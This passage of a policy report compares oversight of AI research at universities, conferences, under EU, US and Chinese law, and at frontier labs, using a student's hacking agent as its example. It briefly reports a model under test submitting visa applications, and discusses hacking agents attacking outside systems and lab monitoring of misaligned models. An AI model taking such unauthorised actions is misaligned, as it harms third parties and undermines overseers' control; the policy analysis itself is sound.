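All six reserve the right to reject a paper that does not comply. Only two ask specifically about misuse, the main danger of releasing the student's agent, and neither asks in every case.

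USENIX Security had the most demanding rules. Under USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), every submission needed an appendix of up to a page. Researchers had to consider everyone their work might affect, including society at large. They also had to describe the harms they had and had not reduced, and justify both doing and publishing the research. USENIX acknowledged that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice. It also warned that approval from an ethics board was not enough, because boards are not expected to understand computer security research well. CCS gave similar advice in its 2026 template.

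Some of these conferences also have their own ethics committees. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied the four leading conferences by analysing their past calls for papers and interviewing 20 researchers, including former chairs. When a reviewer flags a paper at USENIX Security, IEEE S&P or NDSS, one or two members of the ethics committee read it and question the authors. The committee then makes a recommendation, but only the programme chairs have the formal power to reject the paper. At CCS, the chairs of the subject tracks handle ethical concerns.

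USENIX Security first required an ethics section for its 2025 conference, and in the first round it rejected more than 20% of submissions, mainly because the section was missing. The rejections show that a conference can enforce a rule, but the rate is a poor measure of how many papers were dangerous. Some of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed warned that too much regulation would lead people to have a language model write the section instead of thinking about the problem.

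In July 2026 USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) made the previously mandatory ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged, for the 2027 conference. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper and can reject one on those grounds. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, so that everyone can concentrate on work with new or substantial risks. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time if they can recognise those risks without an appendix describing them.

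The conference still requires an open science appendix, in which researchers say how to get their code, data and models or explain why they can't provide them. A student who wants to keep her agent private therefore has to explain why, while one who releases it might not have to write about ethics unless a reviewer asks.

### NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

The student might instead submit to one of the three big general conferences on machine learning, the field behind most modern AI. These conferences handle ethical problems in broadly the same way. A paper's scientific reviewers can flag a problem, which may lead to a separate ethics review.

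The procedure is clearest at NeurIPS. Reviewers and area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, can flag a submission that may violate the conference's code of ethics. Ethics reviewers then comment, the authors can reply, and the scientific reviewers take the comments into account. Under the handbook from NeurIPS (2026), ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can do so in extreme cases, however good the science. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers and described the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. When NeurIPS rejected papers on ethical grounds in the past, it gave the authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

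Under the NeurIPS code, researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. This would discourage some people, but someone intent on misuse could simply agree and ignore the terms. Researchers should also make enough information available for others to reproduce and audit their work. The student could satisfy both parts by restricting access to the agent, but the code leaves it to her and the reviewers to decide whether it is risky enough to need safeguards.

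In 2024 ICML sent suspected plagiarism and other breaches of research integrity to the programme chairs rather than the ethics reviewers. Its 2025 instructions listed categories of concern, including privacy and legal compliance, and ICML expected authors who trained models on copyrighted material to discuss this in an impact statement. For 2026 it replaced the policy in its *Publication Ethics* with separate policies on research ethics and the ethics of peer review. ICLR reserves the right to reject work that violates its code. Shevlane wrote in 2022 that ICLR encouraged authors to include an ethics statement and that its reviewers could flag problems.

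Conferences seem to reject very few papers on ethical grounds, though recent figures are scarce. NeurIPS sent 13 papers to ethics review in 2020 and rejected four. The next year it recruited 105 ethics reviewers and opened the review to any flagged paper, not just those likely to be accepted. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition of changes. Comparable numbers for the other two conferences are hard to find. ICLR (2026) reports that 779 of 19,525 submissions were rejected without full review, but these rejections were for procedural and content violations of all kinds.

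The volume of papers makes it hard to do much more. ICLR needed over 18,000 reviewers in 2026, most presumably chosen for their knowledge of machine learning. These reviewers have to notice a danger before an ethics reviewer can assess it. Someone involved in the NeurIPS system told a workshop that researchers in the field could not yet identify all the ethical challenges they faced.

### The 2020 impact statements

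NeurIPS began its ethics reviews in 2020, after critics attacked several papers from the year before, including one on a system that generated a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice. The conference also told authors to add a statement of their work's broader impact. The idea came from computer scientists who thought it irresponsible for papers to describe only the benefits of new technology. They hoped to use peer review to make researchers consider the harms.

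About 90% of the 2020 papers included a statement, and the statements averaged seven sentences. Some researchers valued the exercise, but others called it a burden or felt unqualified. One survey respondent said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." In 2021 NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate section and instead had authors report on a checklist whether they had discussed possible harms anywhere in the paper. It still uses a checklist.

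Shevlane argues that conference ethics review influences how researchers write about risk more than it influences the risk itself. A 2021 paper described a way to identify people from their behaviour, tested on how they play chess. The programme chairs wanted more discussion of how others might use the method to identify people in other settings. The authors added a section saying that it was good to study the problem in a harmless domain first, and the conference accepted the paper with the method still available for anyone to use. Another paper, about controlling the text that language models produce, satisfied an ethics reviewer after its authors copied a phrase from the review.

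He traces the problem to the conference system, which judges one paper at a time. Most papers add a small improvement to methods that thousands of people will combine in unpredictable ways, so their authors can't say much about the effect on society. Authors also want their papers accepted, which encourages them to write bland statements. When a team submitting to ICLR wrote that advanced AI might escape human control, a reviewer complained that this lacked nuance, and the team replaced it with a statement that they could foresee no negative social impact. Finally, accepting or rejecting a paper is a crude way of controlling a technology.

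The argument about small improvements is persuasive for a paper on a new training algorithm. It applies much less to the student, whose paper would come with a tool that has an obvious criminal use. A reviewer could reasonably ask her to keep the weights private. But Happe and Cito's results, which came several years later in a field where the danger is clear, are consistent with the rest of his criticism. Happe and Cito expect the gap between acknowledging misuse and preventing it to persist under the new security rules, because researchers can satisfy most of those rules by describing stakeholders and harms.

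### Why review comes too late

Conference reviewers see a project only after the experiment is finished. By then, the student's agent would have made its 100,000 attempts, and any attack on a stranger's computer would already have happened. Hantke and colleagues cite proposals to have researchers register security studies in advance, or to have boards shared between institutions review the studies early. Either could catch an unsafe test environment before the experiment runs.

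Conferences also have little control over release. NeurIPS and USENIX let researchers post a preprint while a paper is under review. A team that submitted to the 2026 USENIX conference on 26 August 2025 had to wait until December for a decision, but could put everything online in the meantime, and a rejection would not remove it. The biologist Anthony Gitter said in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) that developers can release a model's weights and code at any time on almost any platform. He also said that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about publications and skip the process.

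Conference rules can even speed up a release. For 2026, USENIX Security required researchers to share their code and data openly at submission, before anyone had reviewed the ethics. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, the conference would reject even an accepted paper if the researchers failed to share these publicly and permanently. The call for papers allowed exceptions, including for attack methods that others could misuse before defences were in place. Public computing programmes that expect open results add to the pressure to release.

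In Happe and Cito's audit, researchers who went through peer review did not appear more careful than those who posted preprints. The preprints from their second search discussed ethics more often than the published papers from the first, and all four papers that restricted access to code for security reasons were preprints. None of the differences was statistically significant, and most of the papers came out before the 2026 rules.

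### Results that researchers held back or withdrew

In 1939 physicists at Columbia University found evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. One of them, Leo Szilard, feared a Nazi bomb and argued for secrecy, Shevlane recounts. The group agreed to send new papers on nuclear fission to the journal *Physical Review*, which would record when they arrived but delay publication. This would have protected each scientist's claim to be first. The plan failed because a French team published the key result in *Nature*.

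If an AI researcher withholds a method, another group may publish it the next month, which weakens the case for keeping an idea secret. The case for withholding a finished model is stronger, because criminals who learned how to build a hacking agent from a rival paper would still have to train it themselves. The four teams in the audit that restricted access to their code seem to have made roughly this compromise, publishing what they had learned without giving everyone the tool.

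Researchers have also withdrawn papers because of how they did the work. A team at the University of Minnesota tested whether it could get vulnerable code into Linux, a widely used operating system, by sending changes with hidden flaws to its volunteer developers without their consent. IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its 2021 conference, but the team withdrew it after the developers protested, and admitted that it should have worked with them from the start. Nine of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned this case when explaining why conferences had become stricter. The Zurich researchers dropped their Reddit paper for similar reasons.

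In both cases, the people the researchers had experimented on found out and complained. A released model has no such group to object. The people a hacking agent will harm do not know this in advance, and by the time they find out, the model will have spread.

### Openness and restraint

Supporters of openness have good reasons for wanting the student to release her agent. An agent's success rate can depend on details that a paper leaves out, such as the wording of a prompt, so other researchers may need the code and the model to check her claim. Defenders could run the agent against their own systems and fix the flaws it found. In 72% of the audited papers, researchers justified their work by saying that security testers are scarce or that more people should have access to security testing. Academics who can study a model directly also don't have to rely on a company's account of what it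 can do.

Caution has drawbacks too, and it is hard to know how much is enough. The synthetic DNA maker Twist Bioscience worked with Microsoft to test whether AI could redesign proteins to evade the screening of DNA orders. Some of the redesigned proteins did, and the companies published a report only after a long review of the risks. James Diggans of Twist told the National Academies workshop that the reviewers' opinions varied widely, and that the most cautious could have outsized influence because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreement by making the proteins to see whether they were dangerous.

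Gitter would make openness the default and restrict access only for very specific reasons. Most university models are harmless, so treating them all as dangerous would waste a lot of effort. But a release is permanent, and the reasons for restraint are unusually specific when a tool is built to attack software. Defenders have to repair every vulnerable system because an attacker needs to find only one they missed.

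*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* proposes letting universities block the transfer or deployment of dangerous research, particularly for military purposes, but not its publication. This would protect academic freedom better than a power to censor papers. The distinction is harder to apply to open-weight models, because posting the weights both publishes the research and transfers the tool. To block a release, a university would have to treat the upload as a transfer, which many researchers would see as censorship.

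The need for replication justifies giving the agent to people who will check it, but not to everybody. USENIX's 2027 rules let researchers submit files for reviewers to examine in confidence and state that they will not release them publicly. The student could do that, publish her results, and offer the agent to established security teams. Researchers without the right connections might find it harder to get a copy, and someone would have to keep answering requests after she graduated. The protection would also be temporary, because a skilled group with her paper and about €12,000 could train its own version.

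## Do AI laws apply to universities?

AI laws are more likely to apply to the student if she publishes her agent, since they mostly don't regulate research. Even then, she would have few duties under them. The main laws cover very large general-purpose models, sensitive uses such as hiring, and services offered to the public, and her agent doesn't fall into any of these categories.

### Two research exclusions in the EU

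The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, who develop an AI system or model and place it on the market or put it into service. Universities can be providers, including those outside the EU whose models reach the EU market. Two provisions protect research.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exclusion has no time limit, but it ends once the AI is used for another purpose. A university that trained a model for an experiment and later used it to screen job applicants would have to comply with the Act. The Zurich team retrained GPT-4o solely for its Reddit experiment, so the exclusion would probably have covered that model even if Zurich were in the EU.

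Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development of any kind, including a company's work on its next product. The exemption ends when someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) warns that neither exclusion protects work on the few uses of AI that the Act prohibits, such as certain kinds of manipulation. This seems to conflict with Article 2(6), which exempts pure research systems from the whole Act.

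The AI Act does not define scientific research. No EU law defines it in a binding provision, according to *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026). The European Commission has proposed a definition for the EU's data-protection law, and Wyber expects it could become a reference point for other legislation. People who have to apply the AI Act have asked for clearer guidance on its research exemptions, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (January 2026).

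The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, now start in December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release issued when members approved the amendments, said they kept the Act's main provisions.

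### Does posting a model count as putting it on the market?

Universities rarely sell models, but they often post them online. Under the Act, a provider places a model on the market by supplying it in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Act's recitals (introductory notes) list direct download as one way to place a model on the market.

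Wernick and Meding think that posting a model can take it outside the research exclusions. They argue that research is a systematic investigation, which a team can complete without uploading anything. They also point out that major conferences encourage researchers to publish their models, so the Act could impose a manufacturer's duties on people following normal scientific practice.

Wernick and Meding consider three objections to applying the EU AI Act to universities: the EU protects freedom of science as a fundamental right; the Act is partly a product-safety law, and research is not a product; and a university that gives a model away is not engaged in commerce. The third seems the strongest. Under EU guidance on product law, whether an activity is commercial depends on the circumstances of each case, such as how regularly someone supplies a product and why. Occasional supplies by hobbyists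 and charities are not commercial, but non-profit organisations can still engage in commercial activity, and Wernick and Meding read the term broadly enough to include professional work.

Under that test, a student who posts one model alongside a paper has a good case for staying outside the Act, and a much better one than a university that releases a series of models and encourages businesses to build on them.

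Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by stating that a model is only for research and making users agree to this, as Wernick and Meding recommend. They admit that the approach works poorly for general-purpose models and fails where the risks are obvious. It can also lose researchers the relief that the Act gives to open-source models, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines do not treat a research-only licence as open source.

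### What a provider of a general-purpose model must do

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the Commission's rough test, a model qualifies if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The Vista cluster in Texas could perform that much computation in about five days. Neither the European language model EngGPT2 nor the genome model Evo 2 would meet the test. EngGPT2 took less computation to train than the threshold, and Evo 2 took far more but generates DNA sequences.

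Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

An open model is exempt from the first two requirements if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it and the provider publishes its weights and basic technical information. The provider must still produce the copyright policy and the data summary, but the public could not learn from either whether the model can help with a cyberattack.

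The rules become much stricter at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, where the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. This total includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data as well as the main training run. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. It must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to open models too. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities to be equivalent.

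These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### When someone else deploys a university's model

If a university posts an open-weight model and a company builds it into software that ranks job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and will have to meet the rules for such systems. The university keeps any duties it had as the provider of the underlying model. A university spin-off that sells such software is in the same position as any other company and does not inherit the university's research exclusion. It can rely on Article 2(8) while it is still developing the product.

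Retraining a general-purpose model can also make someone a provider, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the student began with Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, the threshold would be about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Her project uses 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 750 times less.

Her agent would probably fall outside the AI Act's other main categories too. The list of high-risk uses does not include hacking, and the Act largely exempts open-source systems outside the high-risk and prohibited categories. So if she posted the agent online and Europeans downloaded it, she would probably have no obligations to them under the Act.

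This division of responsibility works reasonably well for a company with customers and a known address. It does little to stop a criminal who downloads the agent, because the criminal will not comply and the student has no duty to prevent the misuse. Ordinary criminal law applies to the attack, but only after the damage has been done.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, has two tiers:

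- A **frontier developer** has trained such a model or started to. It must publish basic information when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers.
- A **large frontier developer** also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of its risk assessments.

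Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 has no exemption for academic research. Its revenue test would not exclude the richest universities, because it counts all revenue, not just sales of AI. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year, so if it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it could be a large frontier developer, like OpenAI. It is less clear whether the law covers the University of California, which is public, because the law applies to a "person" and does not define the word.

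For now, the computing threshold keeps universities out, since even JUPITER would need months without other users to reach it. A group cannot reach it by retraining someone else's frontier model either, because the definition of a frontier developer counts the computing that the developer itself used or intends to use. The student could start from the largest open-weight model and still be tens of thousands of times below the threshold.

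New York copied these two tests in its RAISE Act but added an exemption. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text from the New York State Senate excludes accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. It also excludes Empire AI, the state's shared research computing consortium. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* identifies this exemption as a difference between the two laws.

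The National Law Review described a condition on the exemption that does not appear in the final text. The exemption depends only on where the university is and what kind of work it is doing. Columbia would qualify for research, but probably not for running a commercial chatbot. Stanford would not qualify even if New Yorkers used its model. It is as unclear in New York as in the EU whether releasing weights is part of "academic research."

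A university spin-off in New York is not exempt for models it trains itself. But if an exempt university trained a frontier model and sold it to a spin-off, the spin-off might also avoid the law. The law's definition of a developer covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and the buyer would have done neither. A court might reject this literal reading, and no university is close to training such a model.

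Congress could replace both state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Universities are below the state laws' thresholds, so losing those laws would change little for them. A federal power to block models could matter more if Congress doesn't limit it to companies.

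### China's line between research and public service

China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the domestic public. The rules have no computing threshold, so they cover even a small chatbot if it is public, and the exemption applies to private experiments of any size.

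Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and prevent prohibited content. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A Tsinghua University team that tested a model in its own laboratory would be exempt, but it would have to comply if it opened the model to the public as a chatbot. The company that developed GLM-5.1, the open-weight model in the ExploitGym test, began as a Tsinghua spin-off and must comply when it offers public services in China.

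The rules apply less clearly when a Chinese university only posts a model's weights, because they cover services, and a file that people run on their own machines is arguably not a service. Anyone who then uses the weights to run a public chatbot in China is clearly providing one. China's separate requirement for ethics committees can apply earlier, while the work is still research.

| Law | Trigger | Research exemption | Effect on a university |
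|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market; more than about 10²³ FLOP as a guide | Pure research, and development before release | Possible duties after posting a large model; fewer if it is open source |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Same, ending on release | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, even for open models |
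| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; further duties above $500 million in revenue | None | None at present, because of the computing threshold |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Academic research at accredited New York colleges, and Empire AI | None at present; colleges elsewhere have no exemption |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Research and internal use | Duties if the university opens a service to the public |
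| Drafts in Congress | Not settled | Not settled | Could override state laws |

### Applying the laws to Apertus

Apertus is the academic model closest to these thresholds. Its developers are in Switzerland, outside the EU, but they released it for anyone to download, including people in the EU. Its licence allows commercial use, so it would be hard to argue that research is its only purpose. The developers could still argue that giving it away is not a commercial activity, but they prepared for the Act by publishing documentation for the EU's code of practice and a summary of the training data.

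If the Act applies, Apertus is a general-purpose model, since it generates text and took far more than 10²³ FLOP to train. It came out in September 2025, a month after the duties began for new models. Because it is open source, its developers need only the copyright policy and the data summary, and do not have to appoint a representative in the EU.

Another update the size of Apertus 1.5 would take the model past the systemic-risk threshold and could give a group of universities some of the same duties as OpenAI and Google. The universities could ask the Commission for an exception because Apertus is less capable than leading commercial models. If that failed, they would have to test it for dangerous capabilities and manage the risks. The duty to guard against theft would make little sense for weights that anyone can download.

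In the United States, Apertus would trigger neither state law, because its total compute is about a twelfth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. If its developers crossed that threshold, New York's exemption would not cover them, because their universities are not in New York. In China, the duties would fall on whoever used Apertus to provide a service to the public.

### Why lawmakers exempt research

*Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives the EU's stated reasons for the exclusions. Lawmakers wanted to support innovation, respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research. There is also a practical argument for the exclusions. Wernick and Meding say that researchers lack the time, money and expertise to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include managing risks and keeping records for as long as the product is in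 use. A doctoral student who tries ten versions of a model in a week should not have to document each one as a product.

California's legislators had the narrower aim of tracking the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's sponsors narrowed it in response to opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the computing threshold and dropping a requirement for independent audits.

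Critics of the EU's exclusions worry that companies will disguise product development as research. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which is about medical AI, gives hypothetical examples such as deploying a system offshore, adding live data to a simulation, or splitting a model across several systems. Wernick and Meding also do not want companies to use the exemptions as a loophole, but they would still give academics a clear right to publish, perhaps with a label warning that the model does not yet comply with the Act.

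The more serious safety problem is that an exemption based on who does the work, or why, doesn't depend on how dangerous the work is. The student's agent could attack a stranger's computer during training, well before release. Under the same recital, researchers are expected to follow recognised ethical and professional standards (artificialintelligenceact.eu). But recitals are not binding, and the ethics boards that apply those standards mostly protect research participants.

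The computing threshold in California's SB 53 now excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models as well as academic ones. The legislature noted in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, with input from academics and others.

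Lowering the threshold would not be enough to bring the student under California's law. The state would have to cut it by a factor of more than 30,000, and the law would then cover many harmless university language models. It would still not apply to her if it still covered only general-purpose models, because she trained hers to do one thing.

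## How does university oversight compare with practice at frontier labs?

Frontier labs have longer rules about dangerous models than universities do. University rules mostly depend on the subject of the research, such as people or pathogens, or on who funds it, while frontier labs base theirs on what a model can do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each written a safety framework. California now requires large developers to publish one and follow it, but each company still chooses most of the contents.

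### What the labs test for

A safety framework starts with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could help cause a disaster unless its developer adds safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect in July, has four:

- helping people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
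- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
- being able to carry out sabotage, in systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets
- replacing all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a comparable cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has thresholds for hacking and, more tentatively, for manipulating people on a large scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has risk tiers for hacking, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's list doesn't include hacking, though the company has other policies for risks it considers less than catastrophic.

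Google tests a new frontier model for dangerous abilities before its first release outside the company. Testers give the model tools and extra computing time, because people who misuse it would probably do the same. They also set an alert threshold, which should flag a model likely to become dangerous before the next full round of tests. If a later version is much more capable, staff decide whether to test again. When a model reaches a critical threshold, they add safeguards, try to defeat them, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

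Someone inside the company then has to approve the release. At Google DeepMind, a committee called the Launch Review forum does this, according to Google (2026). At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether staff have assessed the risks adequately and whether development or release can go ahead.

Frontier labs publish part of their safety work. A new model comes with a system card describing its abilities and safety tests. Under its safety policy, Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

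Labs also keep some control after release, because customers usually run the models on computers the company controls. Anthropic uses programs that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, exempts some users it trusts, and pays people who find ways around the blocks. Google can give a model to a small group of trusted testers before completing the full assessment if its internal reviewers consider the risk acceptable.

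Google recommends a security level for each critical threshold, using the five-level scale that Nevo and colleagues developed for RAND. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for a model that reaches the hacking or weapons threshold. This is the second-lowest level plus protection against dishonest employees and well-funded criminal groups. The extra measures may include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and staff who can respond to a break-in at any hour. Google recommends Level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. An ordinary academic cluster would struggle to reach even Level 2+.

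### Weak points in the frameworks

Google requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a dangerous model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use the model or develop it further. It reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with dishonest employees. These measures do little about an agent that misbehaves during training. Google's separate rules for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, also cover high-risk uses inside the company. However, Google can keep developing a model before judging those safeguards adequate, as long as it protects the model from theft.

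Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. OpenAI still bases its approach on its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as it confirmed when it published a newer document (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but objects that it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

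Labs also adjust their promises to what their rivals do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy was to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a list of measures it expects to take alone and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if only careful companies stop, careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Google can likewise consider which abilities other public models already have.

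This reasoning makes sense for a single release, since adding another model with a widely available ability may add little danger. But if every lab follows it, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring extra approval of the Risk Report when comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to go ahead. Both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

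Outside reviewers have a limited role. Anthropic must get a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the research-automation threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, they see almost the whole report, and they can publish their disagreements. The trust can also demand a review in other cases. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's framework, calls the framework's governance section thin and says the company still relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

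### What governments have arranged with the labs

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. The order directed several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, to act within 60 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, advises developers to prepare for classified tests and to allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules.

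The government has used other powers more forcefully. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice.

After a series of safety failures, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement with four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is legally voluntary.

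The accord contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before anyone outside had reached a conclusion about its safety.

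The government's AI task force has also told labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A State Department spokesman told Semafor that the task force's first action followed an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). No university signed the accord, and the June order concerns models more advanced than any university has trained.

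### Universities and labs compared

The table compares a typical American university with the three labs. The lab column mostly describes what companies have promised, which may differ from what they do.

| | University | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The principal investigator, unless a specific rule gives someone else a say | Executives and internal launch committees |
| What triggers review | Human participants, living material, and the conditions of some grants | A new frontier model, a large gain in ability, or a capability threshold |
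| Tests for dangerous abilities | Not usually required | Before the first public release, with repeats if abilities grow a lot |
| Security | Shared machines with many users | Restricted access, with stronger protection at higher thresholds |
| Monitoring | Cluster staff look for overload and break-ins | Staff look for misuse by customers and, increasingly, for misbehaviour by models in internal use |
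| Release | Authors can post a model whenever they like | The company must approve, and customers usually use a hosted model |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside members of ethics boards, peer reviewers, and anyone who reads or downloads the work | Evaluators whom the company selects, with auditors to follow |
| Penalties | Suspended accounts, university discipline, and loss of grants in some fields | Fines under state and EU law, and lawsuits |

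### What universities have and labs often lack

American university officials cannot overrule an ethics board that refuses a study, while Anthropic's chief executive takes part in the final decision on the company's own Risk Reports. The Common Rule generally doesn't require an ethics board for research that a company pays for itself. A lab that repeated the Zurich experiment with its own money might therefore have no outside committee to warn it about deceiving people.

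Academics also publish their methods in more detail than frontier labs do. Happe and Cito could audit 54 hacking agents because the agents' developers had written papers about them. Nobody outside a lab could audit its internal experiments this way, and Anthropic's policy allows the company to remove training methods and other trade secrets from public Risk Reports. Openness spreads dangerous tools and knowledge about them, but it also lets outsiders find mistakes that a research group has missed or prefers not to discuss.

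Peer review adds to university oversight. A conference chooses the reviewers, while a lab usually chooses its own evaluators and decides how much they can see. Conference reviewers see the work late in the research process and may know little about misuse, but they have no contract with the researchers they judge.

University researchers also face less commercial pressure. In late September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, according to Basu. Delaying a model can cost such a company a lot of money. A professor who delays a paper may lose credit for a discovery, which matters to a career, but the university's income rarely depends on the paper. Academics therefore have more room to be careful, although no rule requires them to be.

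### The OpenAI incident

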